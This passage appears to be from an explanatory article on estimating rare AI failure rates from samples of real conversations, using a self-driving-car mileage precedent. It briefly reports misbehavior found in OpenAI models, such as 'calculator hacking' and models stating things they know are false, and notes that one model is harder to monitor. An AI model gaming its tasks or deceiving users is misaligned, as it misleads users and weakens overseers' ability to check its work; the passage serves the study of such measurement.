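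Large samples also allow a search for failures that nobody has defined in advance. The researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. They assumed the search would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurred in one of every 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, the researchers could rule out, with 95% confidence, any that was more common than that.

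This limit is much higher than the 1 in 233,000 that the rule of three gives for 700,000 tests, because the rule assumes the checker never misses a case. The limit also depends on the assumption about the search, which has little support. The main evidence is that the search would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before its release, but that behavior was fairly common.

OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it recommends separate tests for rare, serious harms.

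Production traffic has no answer key. The same grader marks the simulated and real replies, so similar failure rates don't show that the marking is right. The grader's false alarms raise both rates, and failures it never detects are missing from both.

For some behaviors, the grader also needs to read the model's reasoning, because only the reasoning shows that the model knew a statement was false. This may become harder. OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6 Astra describes automatic monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, so those conversations don't need to be sampled. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

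A sample of production traffic also misses future users and some current ones. Williams and colleagues left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, as well as business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and programs that use the models directly. An attacker who avoids the ordinary chat service would be missing from the sample. New abilities can also attract new uses that don't appear in conversations with the old model.

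The rates change over time even when the model stays the same. In the earlier GPT-5 releases, the median week-to-week variation within one release was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes that OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release. A rate from two weeks of traffic can therefore have a small statistical error and still be a poor estimate for the following month.

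### Road vehicles as a precedent

The American research organization RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and by the rule of three, the required distance is 3 divided by that rate. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Even cars with one-fifth of the human death rate would have only about a 55% chance of driving that far without a death.

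How much a given mileage shows depends on how common the accident is. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles. The accident counts in the table are invented, as are the human rates for the first two types.

| Type of accident | Expected at the human rate | Observed in the fleet | Upper bound on the fleet's rate, relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, one per million miles | 100 | 20 | 29% |
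| Serious, one per 10 million miles | 10 | 2 | 63% |
| Fatal, 1.09 per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 0 | 275% |

In the first two rows, the fleet has one-fifth as many accidents as human drivers would. For minor accidents, this is strong evidence of a large improvement. For serious accidents, it shows an improvement, but perhaps only a modest one. For fatal accidents, even if the fleet has had none, its true rate could be almost three times the human rate. A large drop in minor accidents makes a drop in deaths more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the two can have different causes.

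A fair comparison with human drivers also requires similar driving conditions. If the fleet drives mostly in good weather on city streets, the human rate should too come from such driving. This is the same problem as applying a flip-flop error rate from one distribution to another, except that nobody knows the exact probabilities of the different road conditions.

Language models can accumulate experience much faster than cars because one model can hold many conversations at once, but their failures are harder to count. Police and hospitals record road deaths whether or not the manufacturer looks for them, whereas a false answer may go unrecorded unless the user notices and reports it.

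In both cases, the old record may not apply to new software. If a manufacturer replaces the driving software after 200 million miles without a death, those miles count fully towards the 275 million only if the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Language models are replaced often. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.1 covers less than a month of conversations, and the sample for its successor starts two days later. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, became less common in GPT-5.2, and then became more than three times as common in GPT-5.4.
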